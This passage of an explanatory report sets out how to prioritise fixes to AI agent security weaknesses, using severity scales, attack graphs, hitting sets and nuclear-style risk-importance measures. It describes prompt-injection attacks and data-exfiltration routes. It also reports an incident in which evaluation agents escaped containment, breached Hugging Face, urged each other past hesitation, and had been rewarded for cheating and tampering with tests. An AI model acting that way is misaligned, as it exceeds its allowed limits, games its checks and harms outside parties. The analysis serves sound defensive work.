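| All three | 0.0025 | 7.7, or 6.2 if the safeguards now count as strong |

The score uses the same mitigation factor for any partial safeguard, whether it stops a tenth of the attacks or nine tenths. The outbound block makes a leak five times less likely but doesn't change the score. The three fixes together make a leak twenty times less likely, but they lower the score by only a fifth, even if an assessor accepts that they make the safeguards strong. The score also leaves out the engineering time for each fix and the outbound block's protection against a second route, the malicious tool.

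OWASP acknowledges some of these limits. It calls the 0.67 a provisional value that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. It also tells assessors to compare severity bands and ignore decimals within a band, because the numbers only indicate rank order. This advice produces many ties. In the first seven of OWASP's ten scored examples, the CVSS scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, but the final scores all lie between 8.9 and 10.0, and six of the seven are "critical". OWASP is developing an SSVC-style decision tree to go with the score and turn the bands into decisions.

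The list of factors is more useful than the total when the underlying flaw is minor. OWASP describes a flaw whose CVSS score of 2.1 rises to 7.1 because of the agent around it, and recommends restricting the agent in such cases, for instance by limiting its tools or memory. When the CVSS score is already high, restricting the agent barely lowers the total. If an employee had to approve every record lookup, the assistant's autonomy would fall from 1 to 0 but its AIVSS score would fall only from 7.7 to 7.6, even though a careful employee might stop most of the leaks.

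### Severity classes and jailbreak scores

Microsoft uses a simpler method for its own AI products, classifying each type of weakness by the security harm, with some allowance for how easy the attack is. Prompt injection, the general name for attacks like the planted instruction, is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without that person doing anything, and "important", one class lower, if the victim has to click on something. For attacks that extract training data or copy a model, the class depends on how confidential the material is.

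The planted instruction is therefore critical if the assistant reads email automatically, and important if an employee first has to open the message and ask for a summary. As with AIVSS, the class stays the same if the company improves a filter from 50% to 75%. Microsoft does not rate harmful content, such as instructions for self-harm, on this scale and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. A team choosing between fixing a data leak and fixing dangerous advice therefore has no common measure for them. Despite the large number of new flaws, Microsoft (2026) wrote in May that its criteria for requiring a fix remained the same, though it would keep reviewing them.

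Jailbreaks need a different kind of scale, because the attacker is usually the person using the model and the harm depends on what the model then helps that person do. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in mid-2026, and Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
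- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the level is 0 whatever the other answers are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would be at level 0 because any scanner can find Log4Shell. A developer therefore has to rescore its backlog as public tools improve.

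Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. Two of Anthropic's reasons for raising it matter for setting priorities. The first is that a jailbreak combines with other unfixed weaknesses into something worse, which AIVSS and Microsoft's classes cannot directly represent. The second is that the jailbreak cannot be repaired in the near term. The second reason moves slow repairs up the list, whereas a rule that favours quick fixes would move them down. Both approaches make sense, because a weakness that will stay open for a year may need a temporary safeguard now even if the permanent repair can wait.

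Anthropic has a stake in how the scale treats narrow jailbreaks. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model days after launch because of an alleged narrow jailbreak. On the scale, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth. The rule against lowering a level limits how far a developer can play down its own problems, but the developer still chooses the scores that go into the sum. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, suggests that AI safety researchers could learn from two decades of experience with CVSS, EPSS and SSVC.

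Other jailbreak measures are based on the model's answers or the attacker's costs. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, scores from 0 to 100 how much prohibited content a jailbreak produces and combines the results into a rating out of 10 (Thal, *JEF Framework Expansion*, 2026). The research organisation FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports costs of under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than about $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

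An attacker's cost is a better guide to what to fix than a severity class because it changes when a safeguard improves, so a developer could measure it before and after a fix. But the figure reflects only the attacks that the testers tried. For example, AI Frontiers mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, even though it was one of the two models that withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's test.

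### Frontier safety frameworks

The largest AI developers also have policies for severe risks, known as frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A framework sets capability thresholds, such as a level of hacking skill at which a model could enable serious harm. The company tests its models against these thresholds and must add safeguards to any model that reaches one before deploying it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists these steps as core components.

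This kind of framework assigns a package of safeguards to a model but does not rank the repairs within the package. In the worked example, it might require any assistant with access to customer records to have an input filter, a model that refuses planted instructions and an outbound block. If all three sometimes failed, the company would still have to decide which one to strengthen first.

The company also has to test a model before it knows which safeguards the model needs, so the model may lack them during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards when the models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

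### What OpenAI repaired first

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates of the company's repairs, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the alert of 27 June:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages on a shared server | One team saw this, but the leaders of the later response did not know how significant it was |
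| 27 June | An alert about agents moving through the network | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | An outage of the shared server | Blocked one known route, removed exposed passwords and keys, rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert about misuse of the server's credentials | Began stopping the evaluations and investigating more widely |
| After 19 July | The link to the Hugging Face break-in | Locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and began rebuilding its research security |

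OpenAI's first repair was a reasonable response to what looked like a server problem. It fixed a real flaw in the server and, as a side effect, erased the agents' messages. But by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the server, the agents had internet access and a new message board. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI had left the same agents running with the same goals, next to a service that could still reach the internet.

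OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A better severity score might not have helped much, because in late May and June the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company, and each event could seem minor on its own. The danger came from the combination of a shared server, a way to the internet and agents that kept trying for days. The people who could have stopped the evaluations did not have all of this information. One of the four parts of OpenAI's later plan is a more centralised response to incidents.

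OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists three other parts of the plan: stronger security for research systems, more monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and training that makes the models better behaved. The security changes restrict outgoing network connections and run high-risk code on isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to keep checking whether the protections work. It describes all four parts of the plan as areas of focus and does not rank them.

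### Containment and the cause

A company can stop an evaluation with very little engineering. This works even if nobody understands why the models misbehaved, but the company loses the use of whatever it switches off. In the worked example, the company could disconnect the assistant from the customer database the same day. The chance of a leak through a planted instruction or a malicious tool would fall to zero, and the total risk would drop from 0.09 to 0.02, but the assistant would no longer be able to do its job. Containment like this gives a team time to work on the cause.

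Training was partly the cause at OpenAI, which found cases where a model was rewarded after cheating on a task or tampering with its test environment. These rewards made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

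Removing the unsolved tasks would be quick and, judging by the figures, would probably reduce the misbehaviour. But it would make the test less useful for measuring the abilities of stronger models, some of which might solve those tasks honestly. It also wouldn't change what the models had learned in training, so the misbehaviour could reappear the next time one got stuck.

OpenAI tested another easy fix after the incident. It ran the models with the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product, which tell them to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Few fixes achieve that much with so little work, since the company already had the software. But even a large reduction may not be enough when a company runs a model many times. If 10% of runs had gone wrong before,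 a hundredfold reduction would still leave about one bad run in a thousand, and at OpenAI a single agent's discovery could spread to the others through the message board.

Messages from other agents can also undermine instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents can be manipulated, because they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. A team that relies on instructions should therefore test them with such messages present.

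Anthropic and Meta also have causes to find, having made admissions about their own AI systems similar to OpenAI's, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Finding the cause takes longer and requires more access than containment does. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The Decoder reports that METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, says a thorough investigation would let outside researchers run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. A narrower first inquiry can establish the basic facts sooner, and those are often enough to decide what to switch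 off.

### Where the research on agent security has gone

A developer that wants to fix the causes of weaknesses depends partly on published research, which covers some weaknesses much better than others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 into a grid of seven system layers and four timescales. The layers range from the underlying model, through memory and tools, to interactions with other agents, outside suppliers and governance. The timescales range from attacks that succeed within a single response to attacks that unfold across many sessions or begin in the model's training. Some papers belong in several cells, so the grid has 144 entries.

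Chu judges that the most severe threats lie where the top three layers meet the two slowest timescales. Those six cells make up 21% of the grid but hold only 9 of the 144 entries (6.3%). Seven of the 28 cells have no published defence, although three of them contain documented attacks. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for attacks on the two slowest timescales, so developers cannot use them to check whether a fix for such an attack works.

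The finding depends heavily on one person's judgement, since Chu alone assigned the papers to cells and nobody checked how often a second reader would agree. The survey also mostly leaves out company advisories, red-team reports and talks at hacker conferences, where practical defences may appear first. A small number of papers could mean that an attack is rare or difficult, and the number of papers doesn't measure the damage an attack does. Chu included 26 recent papers specifically because they dealt with neglected areas, and the six cells were still nearly empty, so the gap is probably not an artefact of the selection.

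The Hugging Face incident, three months after the survey's cutoff, is some evidence that the neglected area matters. Many agents cooperated over days through messages that outlasted any single run, and habits picked up in training also played a part. Defending against a common attack such as prompt injection can still be more urgent for an ordinary company, as the three critical Copilot flaws suggest. But a team that takes its list of weaknesses from published benchmarks will list few slow attacks. The worked example also omits them. If the assistant kept notes between sessions, an attacker could plant an instruction that it stored one week and followed the next.

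## Which fixes block every route to the harm?

Severity scores rate weaknesses one at a time, while a map of the routes to the harm shows how they combine.

### Drawing the map

An *attack graph* is a diagram or logical model of the steps an attacker can take and the conditions each step needs. An AND step needs all of its conditions, while an OR step needs only one. The worked example looks like this:

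- The records leak if they go out through the assistant OR an intruder reads them through an employee's account.
- They go out through the assistant if the attacker controls the assistant or one of its tools AND the outbound block fails.
- The attacker gains that control if a planted instruction works OR the company installs a malicious tool.
- A planted instruction works if the input filter fails AND the model does not refuse.
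- The company installs a malicious tool if the tool review fails.
- An intruder reads the records if the staff login checks fail AND the record permissions fail.

Tracing every path through these statements gives the same three routes as before. The outbound block appears only once, although it covers two of those routes.

### Two meanings of "cut"

Reliability engineers draw a similar diagram, called a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. A *minimal cut set* in a fault tree is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the harm, with no failure to spare. The example has three of them, one for each route:

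- Input filter, model refusal and outbound block
- Tool review and outbound block
- Staff login and record permissions

In work on attack graphs, a "cut" means almost the opposite, a set of removals that leaves the attacker no route to the harm. To block every route, a team has to pick at least one control from each of the minimal cut sets that lead to the harm. Mathematicians call this selection a *hitting set*. It is minimal if dropping any control would reopen a route.

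The outbound block covers both routes through the assistant. Without it, the team needs the tool review and either the input filter or the model refusal. The login route needs one of its own two controls. Three options for the assistant and two for the login make six minimal hitting sets:

| Controls to fix | Number of fixes | Engineer-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound block, staff login | 2 | 8 |
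| Outbound block, record permissions | 2 | 10 |
| Input filter, tool review, staff login | 3 | 7 |
| Input filter, tool review, record permissions | 3 | 9 |
| Model refusal, tool review, staff login | 3 | 13 |
| Model refusal, tool review, record permissions | 3 | 15 |

A team with eight weeks could complete only two of these sets. The set with the fewest fixes is the outbound block and staff login, while the set that takes the least time is the input filter, tool review and staff login. Model refusal appears only in the two sets that take the most time, because on this map the input filter blocks the same routes with a quarter of the work.

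Using the map can lead to a very different first fix than using a severity ranking. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, models an intruder who has four attacks available and wants full control of a database server on a small network. One attack, against the remote-login program sshd, gives immediate full control of any machine running that program, so a severity ranking would probably put it first. But the intruder can still reach the database without it, though the network's alarm would go off. The intruder needs all three of the other attacks, so blocking any one of them makes the database safe.

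### Easy and hard cases

For the worked example, a standard method quickly finds the set of fixes that blocks every route in the fewest weeks of work. The graph is like a network of pipes from the attacker to the records. Each control is a pipe, and its width is the number of weeks its fix takes. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the most water that can flow through the network equals the smallest total width of pipes that would stop the flow if closed.

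The planted-instruction branch has pipes of width 2 and 8 in a row, so it carries 2. The malicious-tool branch carries 3. Together they send 5 into the outbound block, which can carry 6. The login branch carries 2, the width of the narrower of its two pipes. The total flow is 7, limited by the input filter, the tool review and the staff login, which are the seven-week set in the table.

The pipe model works here because the attacker passes the controls one after another. Each step requires only that the previous one succeeded, and each fix closes only one pipe. Real systems often meet neither condition.

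Suppose an attacker needs both a password and a code from the employee's phone to steal a login, and has to obtain them separately. The company needs to protect only one of them. In a pipe network, however, two pipes that lead to the same place are alternatives, so the method would close both. A person could correct this by comparing how much engineering time each fix takes. But if the same password also helps with other attacks, the best choice here depends on the choices made elsewhere, and the number of combinations to compare grows quickly.

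The pipe method can also overestimate the time needed when one fix works in several places. Suppose a new identity system takes four weeks to install and repairs both the tool review and the staff login. The company could then block every route in six weeks by adding the input filter. The pipe method would count the four weeks twice, once for each pipe, and give a minimum of ten weeks.

The proof by Jha and colleagues deals with this second difficulty. In their graphs, the same attack can appear at many points, and removing it removes it everywhere. They show that finding the smallest set of attacks to remove is equivalent to finding the smallest hitting set. Each route is treated as a list of the attacks it uses, and a hitting set includes at least one attack from every list. They can also turn any collection of lists into an attack graph with those lists as its routes, so a fast method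 for either problem would give a fast method for the other. The problem is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size.

They therefore propose a greedy method that chooses the attack on the most unblocked routes, removes those routes and repeats. Applied to the controls in the worked example, the method starts with the outbound block, because it covers two routes and every other control covers one. That leaves only the login route, which either of its controls would block. The method picks the one with the lower cost, the staff login, and so finds the smallest set of controls that blocks every route.

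The greedy method doesn't always find the smallest set of fixes. Suppose there are six routes, and fix X blocks routes 1 to 3, Y blocks 4 to 6, and Z blocks 2 to 5. The greedy method starts with Z because it blocks the most routes, but then still needs X for route 1 and Y for route 6. It uses three fixes when X and Y would have been enough.

If no fix blocks more than *d* routes, the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d* times as large as the smallest one. In the worked example *d* is 2, so the limit is 1.5 times, or three fixes at most. The limit is about 2.9 times for *d* = 10 and about 5.2 times for *d* = 100. It applies to the number of fixes, not the weeks they take. A team that wants to minimize weeks can instead divide the weeks each fix takes by the number of routes it would newly block, and choose the fix with the lowest result first. In the example, this leads to the seven-week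 set.

Even counting the routes can be difficult, because a small graph may contain very many of them. Thirty steps in a row with two options each give more than a billion routes. Jha and colleagues show that counting is fast if the graph has no loops and no route uses the same attack twice. The search for good approximations has continued. Saha, Vullinati and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Vulnerabilities and Hardening Attack Graphs for Networked Systems*, developed methods with proven limits on their error and tested them on real and synthetic graphs.

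### Fixing the conditions that make an attack possible

A company can stop an attack only by changing something the attack needs, such as a software version, a network connection or a permission. In *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, Noel, Jajodia and colleagues therefore choose which of these initial conditions to change, rather than which attacks to block. They argue that this removes irrelevant and redundant repairs that a plan based on attacks cannot detect.

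A list of attacks to stop might include "the assistant emails records to a stranger" and "an add-on uploads records to a website". A team that plans a separate repair for each may not notice that both depend on one setting, which allows outgoing connections to any address. Changing that setting stops both attacks. Engineers can also estimate the time needed to change an initial condition, such as this setting, but not the time needed to make an attack stop existing.

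Noel and colleagues also use a more compact graph than Jha and colleagues, whose graph represents every state the whole network can be in. The number of states grows very fast. When Jha and colleagues added two machines, four attacks and a few other details to their small network, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections. Noel and colleagues assume that an attacker never loses access once gained, so they can record each condition and each attack once and ignore their order. This makes the graph much faster to build. Choosing the set of changes that takes the least effort can still be hard, because the hitting-set problem remains.

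### When a team cannot block every route

A large organisation may not have time to complete even the hitting set that takes the least work. Gonda, Pascal and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Attack Graph Representations for Ranking Vulnerability Fixes*, looked for an order of repairs that removes as many attack plans as possible along the way. They counted only the shortest plans, assuming that attackers prefer them.

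The researchers scanned the networks of two real organisations and added a simulated network from earlier research. The real networks had 1,032 and 960 shortest plans, and the simulated one had 48. They scored the flaws with several *centrality measures*, which estimate how important a point is from its position in a graph. Betweenness, for example, reflects how many shortest paths pass through a point. They calculated some measures on a *planning graph*, which arranges the attack in layers, each showing everything the attacker could have achieved by that stage.

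The table gives the correlation between each measure's ranking of the flaws and the number of shortest plans that use each flaw. A value of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness on the planning graph | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1 |
| PageRank on the planning graph | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
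| Centrality on a map of connected machines | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Closeness on an ordinary attack graph | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The best measure differed between the two organisations when the researchers simulated the repairs, although betweenness had looked like the clear winner. In the first organisation, fixing flaws in PageRank order removed plans fastest, despite PageRank's mediocre correlation. In the second, betweenness was best, and most of the measures did no better than choosing flaws at random. On the simulated network, most of the planning-graph measures did badly.

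Overlap may explain part of the difference. Two flaws can each appear in hundreds of plans, but if they appear in the same plans, fixing the second blocks no more of them. The greedy method avoids this by recounting the remaining routes after every fix. The study covers only two real networks, and the researchers could not publish the data, so it is weak evidence for any particular measure. It is better evidence that a ranking that works on a simulated network may fail on a real one. A team that removes all the shortest plans also has to deal with the longer ones.

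### Attack graphs for AI agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts attack graphs to applications in which several AI agents work together. It extends MulVAL, an established program that uses facts about a network and rules about attacks to work out what an attacker could reach. It adds facts about which agents exist, how they communicate, which language model each one uses, that model's vulnerabilities and which safeguards are missing.

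One of the two test applications plans trips using three agents. The first picks out the destination from the user's request, the second researches it on the web, and the third writes the itinerary. In the attack, the request contains an added instruction to rely on a certain blog. Hidden text on the blog recommends a place the attacker chose, and the finished itinerary sends the traveller there. The graph of this attack has three steps. Each step depends on four facts about the system, and the second and third also require the previous step to succeed.

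All twelve facts are necessary, so removing any one blocks the route, but most are part of the application's purpose. A trip planner is not much use without an agent that reads requests and another that searches the web. The obvious weakness to fix is the first agent's lack of *input sanitisation*, a check that removes harmful instructions from incoming text.

The other application answers email. The attacker first sends a message that tricks it into revealing its instructions, then uses them to write a second message that makes it search the inbox for confidential mail and send back the results. In the graph, stealing the mail requires the leak of the instructions, but an attacker who guessed them, or found the application's code online, could presumably skip the first message. Including a condition that an attack does not need makes the system look easier to protect than it is. In this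 case, a team might conclude that preventing the leak would protect the mail.

Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. This is a modest test, since they designed the attacks and wrote the rules that describe them. Their database of model vulnerabilities had 44 records, drawn from three papers and the team's own experiments. ATAG does not choose the fixes, and the researchers leave that and tests on larger systems to future work.

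These graphs need AND steps because agents combine abilities. Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two sets of abilities can each be safe alone but unsafe together. A diagram that only links pairs of abilities needs extra points to represent such combinations. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) shows that working out what agents can reach together is equivalent to evaluating rules in a simple form of Datalog, a logic language. MulVAL uses Datalog, so security teams already have much of the software they need.

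*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often dangerous combinations occur among "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Of 1,520 skills collected from a public registry, 651 were safe on their own by the researchers' criteria, and these formed 211,575 pairs. An automatic scan for ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network, flagged 22% of the pairs. People checked a sample of 200 matches and judged about 18% real, after weighting for how common each combination was. That suggests roughly 4% of all the pairs, or about 8,600, are risky in ways that checking one skill at a time would miss.

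A dangerous combination in the graph shows what an agent could do, but whether it does so also depends on the model. In tests, when asked to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least began the download in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. Compliance was highest when no skills were installed.

### Removing one of three conditions

The best-known use of this reasoning for AI agents is *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which points out that stealing data through a planted instruction requires an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Together these form a single AND step, so removing any one of them blocks the theft, however the planted instruction is worded.

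The company's assistant has all three. Removing each would have these effects in the worked example:

| What the company removes | Planted instruction | Malicious tool | Stolen login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to customer records | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Untrusted emails and web pages | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Every way to send data out | Blocked | Blocked | Open |

None of these helps with a stolen login, because that route does not go through the assistant. The company would still need to fix the login checks or the record permissions.

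Willison lists 17 cases in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft on real products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data was sent out. This is often the least disruptive choice, since a product that can't read email or see the user's data may be useless. But "a way to send data out" is itself an OR step with many options. An agent can leak data by sending a message, loading an image from an attacker's website or showing the user a link to click. Blocking one leaves the others open, so a vendor has to find them all.

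Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta gives three ways to protect an email assistant from a planted instruction:

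- It reads mail only from trusted senders.
- It has no access to real private data, for example because it runs in a test environment.
- It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

An agent can sometimes switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet first, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This leaves the agent more useful than a fixed ban would.

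Meta's version covers more than theft, because an agent that can change things may delete files or make payments. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) welcomes this but objects that the original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without private data. Meta changed "safe" to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, also replied that access to *any* sensitive system counts as the second property, so an agent without it cannot change anything that matters. His reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because a team now has to decide which systems count as sensitive.

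Software can enforce such a rule without relying on the model. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that checks an agent's permissions before the agent starts work. If the agent could both read the database and send external email or web requests, the filter removes the external access. The approach is simple and predictable, but it blocks legitimate tasks that need both kinds of access. It also works only if the policy names every permission that lets the agent send data out.

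Many people use agents that break the rule. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an agent that gained hundreds of thousands of active deployments within weeks in late 2025, meets all three conditions. The survey argues that better instructions to the model cannot fully solve the problem, because language models cannot reliably tell a legitimate command from one hidden in a document.

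### Routes that are not on the map

A hitting set blocks only the routes that the team knows about. Jha and colleagues prove that their graphs include every attack possible in the model, but the proof does not cover attacks that depend on a flaw or connection missing from the model. This gap is likely to be larger for AI agents because the available databases contain so few weaknesses.

A team can rebuild the graph whenever it learns something new, which is practical when a program does the work. A better answer is to choose fixes that also block routes nobody has thought of. Suppose the company gives its assistant a memory that an attacker can reach without going through the input filter. An attack through the memory would still have to get past the model's refusal and the outbound block. Four of the six hitting sets include one of those controls and would block it. The other two, including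 the seven-week set that looked quickest, rely on the input filter and would not. When two sets take about the same time, a team has reason to prefer the one whose controls are closer to the harm, because more of the unknown routes are likely to pass through them.

### Fixes that only narrow a route

The method also assumes that a fix removes a step completely, which few repairs to AI safeguards do. In ATAG, for example, a safeguard is either missing or present, and a rule that requires it to be missing no longer applies once someone adds it. An input filter that misses half of all attacks would therefore count the same as one that blocks them all.

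Willison describes how researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against planted instructions and jailbreaks. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Based on the original results, a team that installed one of these defences would have marked the route as blocked on its graph.

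Supporters of the three-condition rule answer that a team should remove abilities instead of adding filters. An agent with no outside connection cannot send data out, however clever the instruction. This is the strongest case for the method, because the fix is complete. But a company often can't remove an ability without losing the product, and the usual compromises are again only partial fixes. Meta acknowledges, for example, that a person who has to approve an agent's actions may approve them without looking.

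On the worked example's map, the eight-week and seven-week sets both block every route. But with the failure chances from the original table, the eight-week set (outbound block and staff login) leaves a total risk of 0.018, while the seven-week set leaves 0.034, almost twice as much. The map also doesn't show the benefit of strengthening a second control on a route that already counts as blocked. For example, after the eight-week set, two more weeks on the input filter would halve the remaining chance of a leak through a planted instruction, from 0.01 to 0.005.

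## How much risk does one fix remove?

The *marginal risk reduction* of a fix is how far the total risk falls when a team adds that fix to the controls already in place. To calculate it, the team works out the total risk using the control's failure chance before and after the fix, then subtracts the second result from the first. This method counts the benefit of a partial repair, which a map of routes does not.

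The total risk in the worked example is 0.09. Fixing the outbound block lowers its failure chance from 0.5 to 0.1, so the planted-instruction route falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and the malicious-tool route from 0.02 to 0.004. The stolen-login route stays at 0.02. The new total is 0.034, and the fix has removed 0.056. The same calculation for each of the six gives:

| Fix | Total risk afterwards | Risk removed |
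|---|---|---|
| Outbound block | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Input filter | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Model refusal | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Staff login | 0.074 | 0.016 |
| Tool review | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| Record permissions | 0.075 | 0.015 |

Fixing the outbound block would remove the most risk even if the fix improved it no more than the other fixes improve theirs, because two routes depend on the block. If the fix only halved the block's failure chance, as the filter and refusal fixes do for theirs, it would remove 0.025 from the planted-instruction route, the same as each of those fixes, and another 0.01 from the malicious-tool route.

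### The values change after each fix

Improving the outbound block leaves less risk on the planted-instruction route for the other fixes to remove. The filter fix, for example, then removes 0.005 instead of 0.025. The staff login fix still removes 0.016, because an attack using a stolen login doesn't pass through the outbound block.

| Fix | Risk removed after the outbound block | Risk removed after the outbound block and staff login |
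|---|---|---|
| Staff login | 0.016 | Done |
| Record permissions | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Input filter | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Model refusal | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Tool review | 0.003 | 0.003 |

A team that ranked the fixes once and worked down the list would choose the filter or the model refusal second, leaving a residual risk of 0.029. If the team recalculated after the first fix, it would choose the staff login instead, leaving 0.018. For the same reason, a team can't add up the values in the first table, which sum to 0.152, more than the total risk.

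The team may not need to recalculate the whole list after each fix. The value of a fix depends on the failure chances of the other controls on its routes. Those chances only fall as the team works, so in this model an old value can be too high but never too low. The team can recalculate from the top of the old list and stop when a new value is at least as high as every old value below it. Here that means recalculating the filter, the refusal and the staff login. The login's new value of 0.016 is higher than the old value of 0.015 for the last two, so the team doesn't need to recalculate those.

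### Four measures from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have ranked safeguards with similar calculations for decades. They start with a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a set of fault trees and related models that estimates how often an accident such as damage to the reactor core would happen. They then calculate how the estimate would change if one component were perfect or useless.

Call the present total risk R, the total if a control never failed R₀, and the total if it always failed R₁. The four standard measures are:

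- *Birnbaum importance* = R₁ − R₀, the gap between having a useless control and having a perfect one.
- *Fussell-Vesely importance* = (R − R₀) ÷ R, the share of the present risk that comes from routes through the control.
- *Risk reduction worth* = R ÷ R₀, how many times smaller the risk would be if the control were perfect.
- *Risk achievement worth* = R₁ ÷ R, how many times larger the risk would be if the control were useless.

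If the outbound block were perfect, only the stolen-login route would remain, so R₀ is 0.02. If it were useless, the three routes would contribute 0.1, 0.04 and 0.02, so R₁ is their sum, 0.16.

| Control | R₀ | R₁ | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 56% | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| Model refusal | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 56% | 2.25 | 3.2 |
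| Outbound block | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 78% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Tool review | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 22% | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Staff login | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 22% | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Record permissions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 22% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The Fussell-Vesely shares add up to far more than 100%, because each route counts toward the share of every control on it. Ranking the controls by these shares always gives the same order as ranking them by risk reduction worth, since both measures depend only on R and R₀.

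The last two columns have different uses. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended risk reduction worth for choosing what to improve and risk achievement worth for choosing what to maintain. In the example, the outbound block is the control to improve, and the tool review and the staff login are the ones to maintain.

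The tool review already stops 96% of malicious add-ons, so improving it would remove little risk. But the only control behind it, an outbound block, misses half of what reaches it. If the reviewers left and the company approved every add-on, the total risk would rise by 0.48, more than eight times what the best fix removes. Moving the reviewers to work on the outbound block for a few weeks could therefore make the company much less safe during that time.

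Risk reduction worth is limited as a guide to repairs because it assumes that a fix makes the control perfect. Suppose the best available fix for the outbound block lowered its failure chance only from 0.5 to 0.4. That fix would remove 0.014, less than any of the other five fixes, yet the block's risk reduction worth would still be 4.5.

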